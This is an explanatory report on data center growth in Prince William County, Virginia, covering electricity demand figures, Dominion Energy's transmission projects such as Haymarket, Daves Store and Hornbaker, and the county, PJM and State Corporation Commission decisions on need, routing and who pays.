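# Data centers in Prince William County, Virginia: electricity demand, Dominion Energy's transmission lines and who pays for them

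## How power reaches a data center in Prince William County, and who decides

Prince William County is a suburban and partly rural county in Northern Virginia, about 36 miles by road from Washington, D.C., with roughly half a million residents. It is part of the largest cluster of data centers in the world. Data centers are industrial buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence, and they use a great deal of electricity. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electric utility, builds the high-voltage lines and substations that supply them. For more than a decade, residents, conservation groups, county officials, Dominion and the data center companies have argued over how much power the data centers will use, whether each new line is needed, and who should pay for it.

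Load is the power that a customer or an area draws from the grid, meaning the rate at which it uses electricity at a given moment. It is usually measured in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), gives a rule of thumb that a Virginia town of 10,000 people has a load of about 10 MW. A small data center needs 5 to 20 MW, and a large one 100 MW or more.

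### Why the campuses spread from Loudoun County

The largest facilities are hyperscale data centers, which serve the major technology companies. Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the industry. The technology company may own the building or lease it from a developer. Developers increasingly put several buildings on one campus, often across many parcels, and a campus can draw hundreds of megawatts or more than a gigawatt. By JLARC's rule of thumb, a 300 MW campus uses as much power as a town of 300,000 people.

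Government laboratories and their contractors drew early data processing firms to Northern Virginia in the mid-20th century, and an internet exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another, brought telecommunications companies in the 1990s. Cheap power, available land, dense fiber-optic cable and, from 2010, a state sales tax exemption attracted more data centers. Data centers also benefit from being close together because data travels between them faster. About half of the state's industry settled in Loudoun County, Prince William's neighbor to the north, most visibly in the "Data Center Alley" north of Dulles airport. By 2024, JLARC found that Prince William was Virginia's fastest-growing locality for data centers.

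The county had sought that growth. Its elected Board of County Supervisors adopted a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District on May 17, 2016, according to a later resolution (Prince William County, 2026). An overlay district adds rules to an area's ordinary zoning. In this one, companies could build data centers "by right", meaning without a special vote of the board. According to Prince William County's *DPA2021-00020*, a review of the district, the stated purpose was to promote data centers where existing infrastructure could support them and to limit the effects on surrounding communities. The district covered about 8,700 acres by 2022.

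That year Loudoun ran short of transmission capacity. Power plants were producing enough electricity, but the lines into parts of eastern Loudoun could not safely carry all the power new buildings would draw. Dominion's long-term forecast had missed a spurt of construction during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Dominion*, a 2023 article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier. Dominion stopped connecting new data centers in the county for three months, then resumed gradually, and some projects were delayed until 2025 or 2026.

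Opponents of data centers in Prince William hoped that the problem behind Loudoun's delays would stop construction in their county too. But Dominion's spokesman, Aaron Ruby, said in an article that 100 Days in Appalachia republished that the company had already built several transmission projects for Prince William's data centers and foresaw no similar trouble. In the trade press, Data Center Frontier's *PW Digital Gateway Advances as Prince William Supervisors Back Massive Project* presented Loudoun's delays as a chance for Prince William to win large deals.

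It is hard to know how many campuses moved for that reason. The overlay was already six years old by then, so the shortage may have sped up the county's growth but did not start it. The advantage also wore off. JLARC reported that Dominion wrote to its customers in July 2024 that new large loads anywhere in its transmission area would take 12 to 36 months longer to connect than before.

Organized opposition began before the shortage. Elena Schlossberg founded the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, a residents' group, in 2014 to fight a Dominion line to an Amazon data center near Haymarket. The Prince William Conservation Alliance is a local nonprofit concerned with land use and natural areas. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional conservation group with its main office in Warrenton, campaigns for more public planning and for data centers to pay for the lines. The Data Center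 Coalition is the industry's trade association. Its president, Josh Levi, has called data centers "the lifeline for our increasingly digitized world".

### From the generator to the campus

Most of the power for data centers in Prince William County comes from gas, nuclear and other plants elsewhere in Virginia and in other states. Jones of the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative told grid planners in a presentation that transmission is critical because Northern Virginia has limited local generation.

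At the power plant, transformers raise the voltage before the electricity enters the transmission lines. High voltage reduces the energy lost along the way, according to Virginia Places' *Electricity Transmission in Virginia*. In a three-phase line, the normal kind for bulk power, the current in each wire is roughly I = P / (√3 × V), where P is the power and V is the voltage between wires. The heat lost in a wire with resistance R is I²R, so doubling the voltage halves the current for the same power and cuts the loss to a quarter.

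The largest lines in this part of the state run at 500 kilovolts (kV), or 500,000 volts. They move power in bulk between regions, and one crosses the Potomac River from Possum Point, in Prince William, to Maryland. At a few large substations, transformers lower the voltage to 230 kV, and 230 kV lines carry the power through the county.

An ordinary neighborhood gets its electricity from a distribution line, after one more large reduction in voltage to 35 kV or less. Supplying a big campus at that voltage is impractical. A 300 MW load draws about 750 amperes in each wire at 230 kV. At 35 kV it would draw nearly 5,000 amperes, and the same wire would lose about 43 times as much energy as heat. The 230 kV line therefore has to run to the campus or very close to it, which is why data centers bring tall towers into places where a shopping center or housing development would not.

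Dominion's Hornbaker project is an example of the last stretch. The Virginia State Corporation Commission approved the lines in its *Final Order* (2025), and they will serve a campus with a planned load of 300 MW in the southern part of the overlay district. Dominion will cut into an existing 230 kV line and run new circuits from there to a new switching station on about two acres. A switching station connects lines through breakers, which can disconnect a faulty section, but unlike a substation with transformers, it does not change the voltage. Another new line will come in from a different direction because a data center has to keep running when one circuit fails.

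Dominion's property ends inside that station, at a set of 230 kV switches near the fence. The equipment on the other side belongs to the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC), a customer-owned utility. Transformers there lower the voltage for the buildings. The place where one utility transfers power to the other is called a delivery point.

Dominion owns the transmission grid and also sells electricity directly to many homes, businesses and data centers. In much of the county, however, the retailer is NOVEC, a cooperative that buys its own power and receives it over Dominion's lines. In September 2025, NOVEC told grid planners that it served more than 60 data centers with a load of about 1,300 MW, and that they made up 59 percent of its peak load in July (NOVEC, 2025). Their share of the summer peak had been 45 percent in September 2023. JLARC expected about 60 percent of future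 data center growth statewide to occur in areas served by cooperatives.

The arrangement can confuse people who live near a proposed line. The data center company that needs the line often has its retail contract with NOVEC, while Dominion picks the route, holds the community meetings and applies for the permit.

### Four sets of decisions

The county's board of supervisors decides first. It zones land and adopts the comprehensive plan, which sets out what kinds of development belong where. Where data centers are not allowed by right, a developer needs a rezoning or a special use permit, and the board can refuse either. The board has used this power often lately. On July 7, 2026, it unanimously rejected a plan amendment for a campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

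On September 22 the county board went further and shrank the overlay district. Under Prince William County's *DPA2026-00006* (2026), parcels that stay inside the new boundary and meet at least one of five eligibility tests keep their by-right permission, so news reports that described the vote as the end of by-right data centers in the county were a little too broad. New proposals outside the boundary need a special use permit, and the district can never expand. Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that data centers are exempt if they already exist, are under construction or have a site plan. Much of the load that Dominion is now building for is therefore unaffected by the vote.

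The board also reviews some substations. At the same September meeting, it unanimously rejected Dominion's proposed substation on Vint Hill Road after homeowners rallied against it in Nokesville. Dominion replied that such projects are "essential to maintaining a reliable grid" for homes, schools and hospitals as well as data centers. The county can make Dominion's work harder at particular sites, but rejecting a substation doesn't reduce the electricity demand it was meant to serve.

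Next, the data center company (or NOVEC on its behalf) sends Dominion a delivery point request, a formal request for a new connection to the transmission grid that specifies a load and a date. In a filing reported by Virginia Business, a Dominion vice president testified that the company receives about ten of these requests a month across its system. Dominion's engineers then study whether the existing lines can carry the load and, if not, what Dominion must add.

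Dominion takes the result to PJM, the organization that runs the grid and the wholesale power market in Virginia and a dozen other states. PJM plans the larger regional lines itself. Each year it tests whether the grid would still meet national reliability standards under the load it forecasts. A connection for one customer is usually a "supplemental" project, which the local transmission owner plans. PJM checks that such a project does not harm the rest of the grid, but does not approve it. In October 2025, for example, Dominion presented a PJM committee with NOVEC's request for a new substation, Sky Lark, to serve a 202 MW data center campus in Prince William by the end of 2030 (PJM, 2025). Dominion described the need in a single sentence on its slide and noted that it would judge the request by its own planning criteria.

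To build a new 230 kV or 500 kV line, Dominion must obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity from the State Corporation Commission (SCC), a state regulator. The General Assembly chooses the SCC's three commissioners. Dominion Energy's project page, *Hornbaker & Devlin Area 230 kV Electric Transmission Project*, describes the SCC's job as verifying the need, approving the route and structures, and reviewing the environmental impact. The Hornbaker case took about nine months. A hearing examiner took evidence and wrote a report, which the commissioners adopted. Four property and data center companies joined as participants, but the county did not, and no member of the public testified at the hearing.

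The federal government and the state share authority over rates. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees PJM and regulates what transmission owners charge for the use of their lines. NOVEC and the part of Dominion that sells power to homes and businesses both pay this wholesale charge. The SCC then sets the retail rates through which Dominion recovers its share, including how much households and data centers each pay. Virginia cannot change PJM's rules, even those that determine what Virginians pay.

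### The duty to serve, and the limits of a county vote

A Virginia utility has a monopoly in its territory and in return must serve anyone there who asks. In an application for lines to data centers in Culpeper County, Dominion Energy Virginia (2025) cited its "legal duty to furnish adequate and reliable electric service" as the reason it must sometimes build new facilities.

A utility's duty to serve customers has no set deadline. The utility must make sure the grid will stay reliable before it adds a large customer, so it can make a data center wait until the necessary lines are ready, as Dominion did in Loudoun. JLARC concluded that utilities seem able to delay a customer for lack of transmission, since they have already done so without legal objection. It is less clear whether they can do so for lack of generation, and one cooperative told JLARC's staff that it did not think it could.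 JLARC recommended that the legislature resolve this by giving utilities the authority to "delay, but not deny" service.

A county that approves a data center campus has little control over the transmission line that follows. Once the campus has its zoning and its owner has asked for power, the utility must find a way to supply it, and the State Corporation Commission (SCC) decides the route. Under state law, the SCC's approval of a transmission line also satisfies local zoning requirements. County officials can comment or take part in the case, but they cannot veto the SCC's decision.

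The county's position is weaker still because it has to vote on the buildings before it knows where the towers will go. In 2022, the supervisors were considering the Digital Gateway, a very large group of campuses beside the Manassas battlefield. Ruby said in the article carried by 100 Days in Appalachia that new lines and substations would be necessary, but that it was too early to work out which. Dominion first had to know the size, location and timing of the development, which is reasonable from an engineer's point of view. Two planning commissioners had suggested a full study of the electrical infrastructure and its effect on customers' bills, and Ann Bennett, a Sierra Club volunteer, wrote to support them.

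The Piedmont Environmental Council has taken the complaint to the state level. In *Three Things Everyone Needs to Know About Data Centers in Virginia* (2025), it wrote, "There's no public plan," and blamed private contracts between Dominion and technology companies for committing every customer to billions in new construction. This overstates the problem for transmission, since PJM and the utilities plan the lines together, and JLARC judged that their process was protecting reliability. The criticism is more accurate for generation, which nobody plans centrally for the PJM region.

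The council's strongest argument is that planners take the load as given. PJM and Dominion work out how to meet a request, and the SCC reviews the line they propose. Of the public bodies involved, only the county board can turn down a campus because it does not want one. Some people JLARC interviewed wanted the state to decide whether a very large load should be met at all, perhaps through an SCC case. JLARC thought this possible in theory, but warned that it would break with long-standing American utility practice and might not survive a court challenge.

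## How much electricity the campuses would need

Dominion's figures for data center demand range from about 4 GW to about 70 GW, depending on whether they cover the power customers have requested, the power they have contracted for, the part of it they use, or the amount planners forecast they will use. People on every side of the dispute call all four "demand".

Dominion does not break the totals down by county. Its contract and meter figures also appear to cover only its own retail customers. If so, they exclude the roughly 1,300 MW that NOVEC supplies to data centers, including many in Prince William.

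### Requested, contracted, forecast and metered

The largest figure is the amount of power customers have requested, which Dominion put at about 70,000 MW in a February 2, 2026 filing with the SCC (JoJack 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). About 25,000 MW was for projects due to connect by the end of 2031, and the other 45,000 MW had no connection date. New requests typically add 2,000 to 3,000 MW a month. The total is nearly three times Dominion's record peak load of 24,678 MW, set during a cold spell in January 2025. But the queue is open to any very large customer, including factories, and many of the projects in it are at an early stage.

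S&P Global (2025) reported after Dominion's autumn earnings call that the company had about 47 GW of contracted data center capacity. Stan Blackwell, who directs Dominion's data center practice, gave a matching figure as of July 2025 in a January 2026 letter to PJM. Blackwell (2026) divided the total among three kinds of contract, which a customer signs one after another.

| Contract | What the customer takes on | Capacity, July 2025 |
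|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter of authorization | A $250,000 deposit for a study of 9 to 12 months, with no duty to go ahead afterward | 30.1 GW |
| Construction letter of authorization | Repaying Dominion's spending if the project is canceled, and deposits on equipment that takes long to deliver | 7.1 GW |
| Electric service agreement | A legal contract for a stated capacity, with collateral, which Dominion requires before it sets a meter | 9.8 GW |

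Dominion treats only the last two as firm, and they came to 16.9 GW. The total has kept growing since, reaching about 48.5 GW in December 2025, according to Utility Dive. On the third-quarter earnings call of October 30, 2026, Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, put it at 54.9 GW, with more than 12 GW under service agreements (DiGangi 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*). Requests and contracts probably overlap a good deal, so they should not be added together.

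Dominion's 47.2 GW of data center contracts includes service agreements for data centers that are already running, and almost two thirds of the total consists of engineering studies that customers can abandon. The Piedmont Environmental Council overstated these commitments in November 2025, when it wrote that the full 47.2 GW was beyond what was currently needed and described the industry's contracts as binding. The council also wrote that Dominion had raised its demand forecast by 17 percent, or 7 GW, since its previous long-term plan. Utility Dive gave the same two numbers for the growth in contracted capacity, not forecast demand.

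Dominion forecasts far less data center demand than its contracts cover. In his letter to PJM, Blackwell projected 16.6 GW by 2046. Dominion has collected detailed meter readings from the data centers it serves since 2013, and uses them to project the growth of its seven largest or fastest-growing customers individually and the other 45 or so as a group. The sum of these projections is the high case. A separate projection for the whole industry is the low case, and Dominion sends PJM the average.

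Dominion then compares the result with its contracts. Blackwell wrote that the firm contracts support the forecast through 2045, since they total 16.9 GW, slightly more than the forecast. This is a weak test because data centers have used much less power than they contracted for. At their 2025 peak, they drew about 4 GW, roughly 41 percent of the 9.8 GW in their service agreements. At that rate, 16.9 GW of firm contracts would mean only about 7 GW of demand. The forecast will come true only if customers fill much more of their buildings or many of the campuses in engineering studies are built.

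Dominion filed its latest long-term plan, known as an integrated resource plan, with the SCC on October 15, 2026. Under Virginia law, as amended by an act approved in April (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), such a plan should combine the utility's forecast of demand with its recommended ways of meeting it. Dominion's plan starts from a load forecast derived from PJM's, according to Dominion Energy's *Modeling Meeting 1 Slides 4.29.26* (2026). Dominion submits its data center forecast to PJM, which includes it in a forecast for the whole Dominion zone, and Dominion then calculates its own load from PJM's forecast (Dominion Energy, 2026). Blackwell's January figure is therefore a good guide to the data center demand behind the plan, but the agreement between Dominion and PJM is not independent evidence for that figure.

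Metered demand is the smallest number and the only one that measures electricity actually used. Virginia's 451 data centers used 3,583 MW in 2024, according to a chart by Blackwell that JoJack cited. These older buildings averaged about 8 MW each, far less than a new 300 MW campus. The 4 GW for 2025 is a coincident peak, the most that all the data centers Dominion serves drew at the same moment.

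Dominion's data center demand rose about 20 percent a year over the past decade, Utility Dive reported, and the company expects similar growth well into the future. But its own forecast, from 4 GW in 2025 to 16.6 GW in 2046, implies growth of only about 7 percent a year. Seven of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounted for 72 percent of demand in 2025, according to Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*. The forecast would change if two or three of those seven changed their plans.

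### The Digital Gateway and Dulles South

The electricity demand of the Digital Gateway, a campus planned along Pageland Lane beside the Manassas battlefield, is hard to estimate because the campus has not been built. The Piedmont Environmental Council gave a range of 2.4 to 7 GW but did not explain how it reached those figures. The range may also cover other projects, because the council referred to "multiple proposals, such as" the Digital Gateway. The council also compared the load to three or four times the output of the nuclear plant at Lake Anna. That plant produces about 1.9 GW, so the comparison fits only the top of the range.

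Even the low figure equals 60 percent of what all the data centers Dominion serves drew at their 2025 peak. The high figure would equal more than half of the growth in data center demand that Dominion forecasts over the next two decades, so it is hard to believe as an estimate of actual use.

Estimates can vary this widely because electricity demand depends as much on the density of the computers as on the size of the buildings, and a developer may not know the density until a tenant signs. In 2020 a consultant estimated that the first phase, on 430 acres, could hold 7 million square feet of buildings. At 100 watts per square foot, those buildings would need about 700 MW. At 300 watts, which is more typical of buildings packed with newer equipment, they would need about 2,100 MW.

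In an August 2022 letter, the applicants told the county that the first phase would need no new overhead lines. As evidence, they enclosed a newspaper article, *Dominion Energy says more power lines needed to support Loudoun data centers* (Brendel, 2022), and a draft report that Phillip Sandino of Data Energy Consulting had written for two real estate brokers in July 2020. Sandino reasoned that Dominion's existing high-voltage lines already crossed the land, and that NOVEC could build substations on the site and run its smaller lines underground, so the county would see "NO NEW OVERHEAD POWER LINES".

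This argument shows that a campus could reach the grid without a long connection, but not that the existing lines had room for the load. Loudoun also had plenty of lines when it ran short of capacity two years after Sandino's draft. In the article that the applicants enclosed, Sami Abdulsalam, a planner at PJM, attributed the shortage to the time it takes for data centers' new plans to reach PJM's models through Dominion. Unlike the applicants, Dominion's spokesman expected the Digital Gateway to need new lines and substations. He was referring to the whole development and they to its first phase, so both could in principle have been right, but Dominion's view was the safer basis for planning.

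Virginia courts have since voided the rezoning. Without it the developers cannot build the campuses, and the project's metered load stays at zero. A successful appeal would restore permission to build, but the project would still need studies and years of construction. The ruling has less effect on the other measures of demand. Blackwell listed control of the site and an engineered site plan among the conditions for an engineering study, but he did not say that a request lapses when a court overturns a zoning vote. Dominion bases its forecast on customers rather than sites, and a technology company that loses Pageland Lane may build elsewhere in Virginia. The statewide forecast would then hardly change, though the case for new lines near the battlefield would be much weaker.

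Dulles South did not get as far before the county board turned it down in July 2026. WTOP News gave its size as 2,000 acres, but acreage is a poor guide to electricity demand. With the building coverage that Sandino assumed for Pageland Lane, the site would hold about 33 million square feet and draw 3 to 10 GW, a range too wide for sizing a transmission line. The board rejected the project before it had a place in the county's plan, so it makes little sense to count any of this as demand that Dominion must meet.

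### Will developers build the campuses and use all the power?

Opponents argue that developers will build the campuses they have proposed, that the campuses will draw the power requested for them, and that the electricity supply will not keep up.

The usual objection to the first step is that many requests are duplicates. A developer with one project can request power at several sites and build on whichever is ready first. The $250,000 deposit to keep a site as an option is small compared with the cost of a campus, which may be billions of dollars. Dominion's queue has no public count of duplicates, but 45,000 MW of it has no connection date, which suggests that much of the queue is tentative.

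The firm part of the demand is growing too. Capacity under signed service agreements rose from 8.8 GW at the end of 2024 to more than 12 GW in the autumn of 2026. Dominion cancels a project if the customer doesn't request a construction letter within 90 days of the engineering study and sign it within another 90. Ridge said in 2024 that the company had seen no evidence of slowing demand (Blume 2025, *Dateline Ashburn*), but Dominion has an interest in saying so because it earns a return on what it builds. The signed agreements are better evidence, and they suggest that many campuses will be built, though far fewer than the 70,000 MW implies.

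The second step is the weakest. Data centers use much less electricity than they contract for, as the 41 percent figure shows. One reason is that operators install computers over several years, so a newly signed building adds its full capacity to the contract total at once but uses little electricity at first. Customers may also reserve more than they expect to need. Blackwell cited the gap between 47 GW and 16.6 GW to illustrate the difference between capacity and demand.

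Dominion's figure for the data center industry's load factor, given in Blackwell's 2025 slides, is about 90 percent. A load factor compares a customer's average use with its own peak use, not with the capacity it has reserved. A campus that has a contract for 300 MW but never draws more than 120 MW has a load factor of 90 percent if it draws an average of 108 MW.

There is a good case for building power lines, at least, to carry more than the campuses use today. Once a customer signs a construction letter, Dominion reserves the capacity, and the customer may eventually use all of it. Engineers who built only for current use would repeat what happened in Loudoun. A campus can therefore require a large line even if it uses a modest amount of power for years. The gap between reserved capacity and actual use also creates a financial risk, which the SCC has tried to limit with minimum charges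 for unused capacity.

### Whether there will be enough generation

Virginia already relies on power from other states, and every plan for the next two decades assumes much higher electricity use. The state's October 2026 energy plan projects that demand will rise 98 percent by 2050, according to WTKR's *Gov. Spanberger unveils Virginia Energy Plan as power demand set to spike* (2026).

Dominion's October plan calls for nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than its present gas fleet in Virginia (Marcellus Drilling News, *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown*, 2026). The previous year's plan included a similar amount of gas, which made up a quarter of its 33 GW of new capacity, while solar made up 53 percent (WHRO, 2025). One of the new gas proposals is a 3 GW plant to power data centers. Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole*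 described it as a test of the limits of the state's clean energy law. In December 2026 Dominion also asked to add 2,800 MW of solar and storage in eight localities, its largest such request so far (Heckt, *Dominion proposes largest-ever increase of solar and storage projects*, 2026).

Data centers run day and night, but solar panels produce nothing after dark. They also produce little early in the morning in January, the month of Dominion's record peak. Gas plants can run at those hours, but they take years to build. Gas already makes up half of the state's installed capacity, according to PJM's *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026).

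PJM holds capacity auctions in which owners of power plants offer to be available in a future year. It tries to buy enough capacity to cover its forecast of peak load plus a reserve. In the December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, the price reached the maximum allowed, about $333 per megawatt per day, compared with about $29 for the year that began in June 2024. PJM still fell roughly 6,600 MW short of its reliability target. The shortfall leaves the region with a smaller reserve than PJM wants for a severe cold spell or heat wave, though it does not make blackouts certain.

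Households pay the auction price through their utility. At $333 per megawatt per day, each kilowatt of peak load costs about $10 a month, so a home using 3 kW at the peak would add about $30 a month to its utility's costs if the utility bought all its capacity in the auction. Dominion's customers are partly protected because the company has more than 20,000 MW of its own generation and earns the auction price on the plants it offers. The demand forecast affects customers' costs before any campus opens, because PJM uses it to decide how much capacity to buy. If PJM expects data centers that never open, customers pay for more capacity than they need.

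JLARC's 2024 study, written before that auction, found that demand in Virginia could double within ten years if nothing held it back, and that building enough to meet it would be very hard. Since then, a shortfall has been measured across the PJM region. The state has also started to examine the numbers more closely, and in November 2025 the SCC directed Dominion to explain how it manages its queue of large customers, which had grown too big for the company's old informal methods.

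The main objection to the third step is that utilities can make new customers wait, so a shortage may lead to a longer queue rather than a grid failure. Data centers could also use less electricity during the few hours when supply is tightest, an option the Virginia State Corporation Commission took up in December 2025. Blume reported that Northern Virginia's data centers have permits for more than 4,000 diesel generators with over 11 GW of capacity, but these are for backup, and running them more often would pollute the air nearby. Neither remedy does much about prices while the region is short of electricity.

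Projections of household bills vary widely. Citing Dominion's 2025 plan, the Piedmont Environmental Council wrote that the average monthly bill could rise from $159 to as much as $381 by 2045, and that every household would pay more than $2,600 a year to subsidize data centers. That sum is twelve times the whole monthly increase, so it includes all the other costs in the plan as well. JLARC tried to isolate the effect of data centers and estimated that they could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. *Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026) reports that bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years under the October 2026 plan. That figure also covers far more than data centers.

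## When a new power line is needed, and where it may run

Engineers must size a transmission line years before a campus is full, so the gap between the power a data center requests and the power it uses also affects cases about new lines. The SCC decides those cases under § 56-46.1 of the Code of Virginia, which applies to most new lines of 138 kV or more. Before approving a line, the SCC must find that the line is needed and that its route will "reasonably minimize adverse impact to the greatest extent reasonably practicable" on homes, scenery, historic and cultural sites, and the environment.

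### What counts as need

The law does not define "needed", but it requires the SCC to verify the utility's engineering, including its load flow model and contingency analysis. The load flow model simulates how power would flow across the grid at a forecast level of demand, and the contingency analysis repeats the simulation with equipment out of service. The utility must also show that its existing rights-of-way, the strips of land it already controls for power lines, cannot meet the need.

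Planners take the load as given, so a single customer's request for power can establish the need for a new line. Opponents object that this makes need automatic, because a company can buy cheap land far from a high-capacity line and create the need for a new one by asking for power.

The objection is largely correct about whether a line gets built. The SCC has decided three of the cases described here, and it found a need in each. The usual defense is a utility's duty to serve, which would mean little if regulators could refuse a line because they disliked the customer. The SCC can still catch a line that is too large, or one that could be avoided by using an existing corridor. It is much less able to catch a forecast that turns out too high, because a line can be correctly engineered for a campus that ends up half empty.

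Opponents have more influence over the route. If the county or at least 20 residents, landowners or other interested parties ask in writing, the SCC must hold a hearing in the affected area. A county that has mapped power line corridors in its comprehensive plan can argue that the utility should use them. It can also ask the SCC to consider the costs and economic benefits of burying a line.

### Haymarket: one customer and five possible routes

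Dominion planned to supply Haymarket, in the west of the county, in two stages, according to papers published by the Town of Haymarket (2014). It would first reinforce the 34.5 kV lines along the town's main street to give one client "bridging power" so that it could start operating, and then build a 230 kV line and a new substation. Dominion applied to the SCC for the new line and substation in November 2015.

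The client planned a campus of three data center buildings. Dominion had signed a confidentiality agreement and would not name the client, but two state legislators said they believed it was Amazon, according to Potomac Local News' *Haymarket power line* (2015).

In June 2016 Neil Joshipura, an engineer on the SCC's staff, testified that the existing local lines could not serve the campus reliably and that Dominion had shown a need for the project. He added that the project would not be needed without the campus's request, the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion reported. The county supervisor for the area and a group of residents endorsed the staff report in a letter headed *Citizens Express Strong Support for SCC Hearing Examiner Staff Report* (2016). The report helped them argue that the campus was the reason for the line, but it did not help them stop the line, because Joshipura treated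 service to one customer as a real need.

Dominion replied that the area would need the line eventually. Its planning engineer, Mark Gill, cited a county analysis showing room for 8.5 million square feet of non-residential buildings and at least 889 homes around Haymarket, according to a follow-up post on the blog, signed JAB. By JLARC's rule of thumb, 889 homes would add only 2 or 3 MW, so the argument depended on the other buildings, and Gill gave no date for them. Dominion later designed the line to carry 1,047 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt, which is far more than three data center buildings would normally draw. The line could therefore serve later customers as well as the campus, but its spare capacity doesn't show that other customers needed it in 2016.

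Dominion's preferred overhead route would have cost about $51 million. Residents preferred a hybrid route along Interstate 66, partly overhead and partly underground, which would have cost about $167 million. Joshipura estimated that a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours would pay 9 cents more for the overhead line or 37 cents more for the hybrid. These amounts were small because all the customers in Dominion's transmission zone, which extends into North Carolina, would share the cost.

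The SCC's hearing examiner preferred a third route, along Carver Road, according to Data Center Knowledge. In an interim order in April 2017, the commissioners acknowledged that a single customer was driving the current need, but found that the project would also help Dominion serve its other customers and support growth in the area, as reported in Green Risks' *Power Lines through Haymarket* (2017). They judged both Carver Road and a route along a railroad acceptable, but preferred the railroad.

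Dominion could not build along the railroad route unless the county withdrew a conservation easement it held beside the tracks, a legal restriction that protected the land from development, according to WTOP's *Va. regulators punt power line decision to Prince William Co* (2017). The supervisors refused to withdraw it. They voted 7–0 to reaffirm their support for the hybrid route, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William vows to fight SCC over power line route* (2017).

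The SCC gave final approval to Carver Road that June. It had said burying the line would be too expensive, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Some of the first Virginians freed from slavery had settled along Carver Road after the Civil War, and the route was at least as controversial as the others. The county denied Dominion the easements it needed there, blocking a second route. Dominion then told the SCC that it could not build the approved route and asked for an overhead line along I-66 instead, according to Potomac Local News' *We're now back to the I-66 overhead Haymarket powerline route*.

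### The law that buried the Haymarket line

The case went back to the SCC for more proceedings in December 2017, according to Potomac Local News' *After a long list of starts and stops the Haymarket power line* (2017). Delegate Tim Hugo sponsored a bill to make the SCC approve the hybrid route, and the General Assembly included the idea in a large electricity law that the governor signed in March 2018. The parties to the case also agreed on the hybrid route, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *The Underground Saga Continues*.

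The law created a pilot program for two partly buried lines of 230 kV or less. Legislators chose Haymarket as one of them by describing its route so exactly that no other project could qualify. The other line had to meet conditions that included local support and an extra cost for burial of no more than 2.5 times the cost of an overhead line. The legislature had in effect overruled the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC), which had judged that burial cost too much. The SCC approved Haymarket's hybrid route on July 26, 2018, according to its *Combined Report* (2018).

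Dominion's 2018 budget for the 5.3-mile line included $101 million for the 3.1 buried miles, or about $33 million a mile, compared with about $8 million a mile for the overhead part. Air cools an overhead wire, but a buried cable loses its heat through insulation and soil, so each cable can carry less current. At Haymarket, Dominion needed two cables for each of the three phases in each of two circuits, or twelve in all. It also needed a $31 million station to connect the overhead wires to the underground cables.

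The line finally cost about $230 million, a third more than the estimate, and entered service in March 2022, eight months late. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Combined Reports* (2024) attributed much of the overrun to drilling under and along I-66. Drilling mud escaped to the surface through fractured rock, and crews had to abandon two holes and drill about 15 feet deeper. They also found other utilities' lines in unexpected places, and waited about ten weeks for the Army Corps of Engineers to study work near the Manassas battlefield. The commission concluded that nobody can estimate the cost or schedule of a buried line with much certainty, especially where it requires this kind of drilling. It also said that buried lines generally work reliably, but take longer and cost more to repair when they fail.

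Residents wanted Amazon to pay for the Haymarket line. Joseph Knight, a resident, wrote to the SCC that the company had bought cheaper land at Haymarket "knowing full well" that the power supply there was inadequate, when it could have built in the county's Innovation business park. Supervisor Candland of the Gainesville District wanted the customer to pay the extra cost. The SCC approved the line without making the customer pay, and Dominion's customers in general have paid for it. The SCC left open the question of who should pay until August 2026, when it ordered Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*).

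### Daves Store: a case without opponents

Most line cases attract far less attention. In February 2024 Dominion applied to build a set of 230 kV lines, known as Daves Store, along a route of less than three miles to connect a data center campus near Gainesville. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's order, no one filed a public comment, signed up to testify or joined the case as an opposing party. The commission approved the project in under nine months, compared with more than two and a half years for the Haymarket case.

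The finding of need was almost the same as at Haymarket. The hearing examiner found that the lines would serve new data center load, support future growth and keep the grid within national reliability standards. This time, nobody disputed the principle that opponents had fought in 2016. This suggests that people join these cases mainly because of where a line will run, which leaves only the SCC's staff to check the utility's evidence of need.

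### Hornbaker and the 300 MW rule

The SCC may have to rule on a line while the campus it would serve is using little power, as in the Hornbaker case, decided in December 2025. NOVEC forecast its customer's demand at 0 MW in 2026, 78.4 MW in 2027 and 300 MW once the campus was complete. Dominion doesn't expect to finish the lines until June 2029, so in 2027 and 2028 the campus will have to find a temporary supply or open more slowly than planned. NOVEC had made three requests in the area, totaling more than 620 MW by 2035.

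The Virginia State Corporation Commission approved the project because it would connect the new customer and correct what the commission called a "300 MW N-1-1 load drop violation" at two other stations that serve data centers.

In this shorthand, N is the grid with everything working. N-1 is the grid after it loses one element, such as a line or a transformer. N-1-1 is the grid after it loses one element, the operators adjust the rest, and it then loses another. Under the planning rule, those two losses must not cut off 300 MW or more of customers' load.

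The rule limits how many megawatts may depend on the same two pieces of equipment. Suppose two circuits supply a group of data centers drawing 250 MW. The rule allows this, even though the whole group would lose grid power if both circuits failed. If the group grew to 300 MW, the utility would have to bring in a third source, even if either circuit could carry the whole load by itself.

This is why Hornbaker has more lines than a simple connection would require. The new lines have a summer rating of 1,573 MVA, more than twice the 620 MW that NOVEC requested. But Dominion said growth in the area would require a third source from the west, which a line from its Devlin station will provide.

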